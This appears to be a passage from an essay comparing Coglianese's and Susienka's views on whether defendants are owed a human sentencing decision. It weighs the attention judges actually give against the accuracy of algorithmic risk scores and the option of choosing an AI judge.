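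Coglianese and Susienka both want people to deal with a human when the stakes are high, but they disagree about what that human has to do. Suppose a kind official spends an hour with a defendant and then tells him the sentence that an accurate system has chosen. Coglianese could accept this if the official gave him real attention, but Susienka could not, because the official didn't make the decision. Now suppose a judge chooses the sentence after only glancing at the file. Coglianese would see no reason to prefer this to the machine. By her own standard, Susienka shouldn't be satisfied either, since the judge hasn't seriously considered what the sentence means for the defendant. On her account, then, a right to a human decision is worth little unless it includes enough time and attention.

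Researchers can test part of her argument by finding out whether reviewers read the file, how often they override the system, and whether judges who rely on scores become worse at judging without them. They can also test her complaint that statistical predictions are about people in general rather than the person being judged. Stevenson and Doleac offer some support for this complaint, because even their best predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. But the scores still sorted many defendants correctly into more and less risky groups, so Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability gives us no information about an individual case.

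Susienka and Coglianese disagree about what people owe each other, so no survey could settle whether people are owed a human decision. If most defendants said they were content to be sentenced by a machine, Susienka could answer that people sometimes accept less respect than they deserve, and if most objected, Coglianese could answer that they had overestimated human judges. The facts still affect the consequences of acting on either view. If software made far fewer mistakes than judges, insisting on a human decision would send more people to prison wrongly.

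Susienka accepts that such costs can sometimes outweigh the moral loss. She would also let people choose an AI judge. They might choose one because human judges have a history of treating people like them unfairly. A Black defendant in Virginia with a high score might have that reason, while a white teenager with the same score might prefer a human judge.
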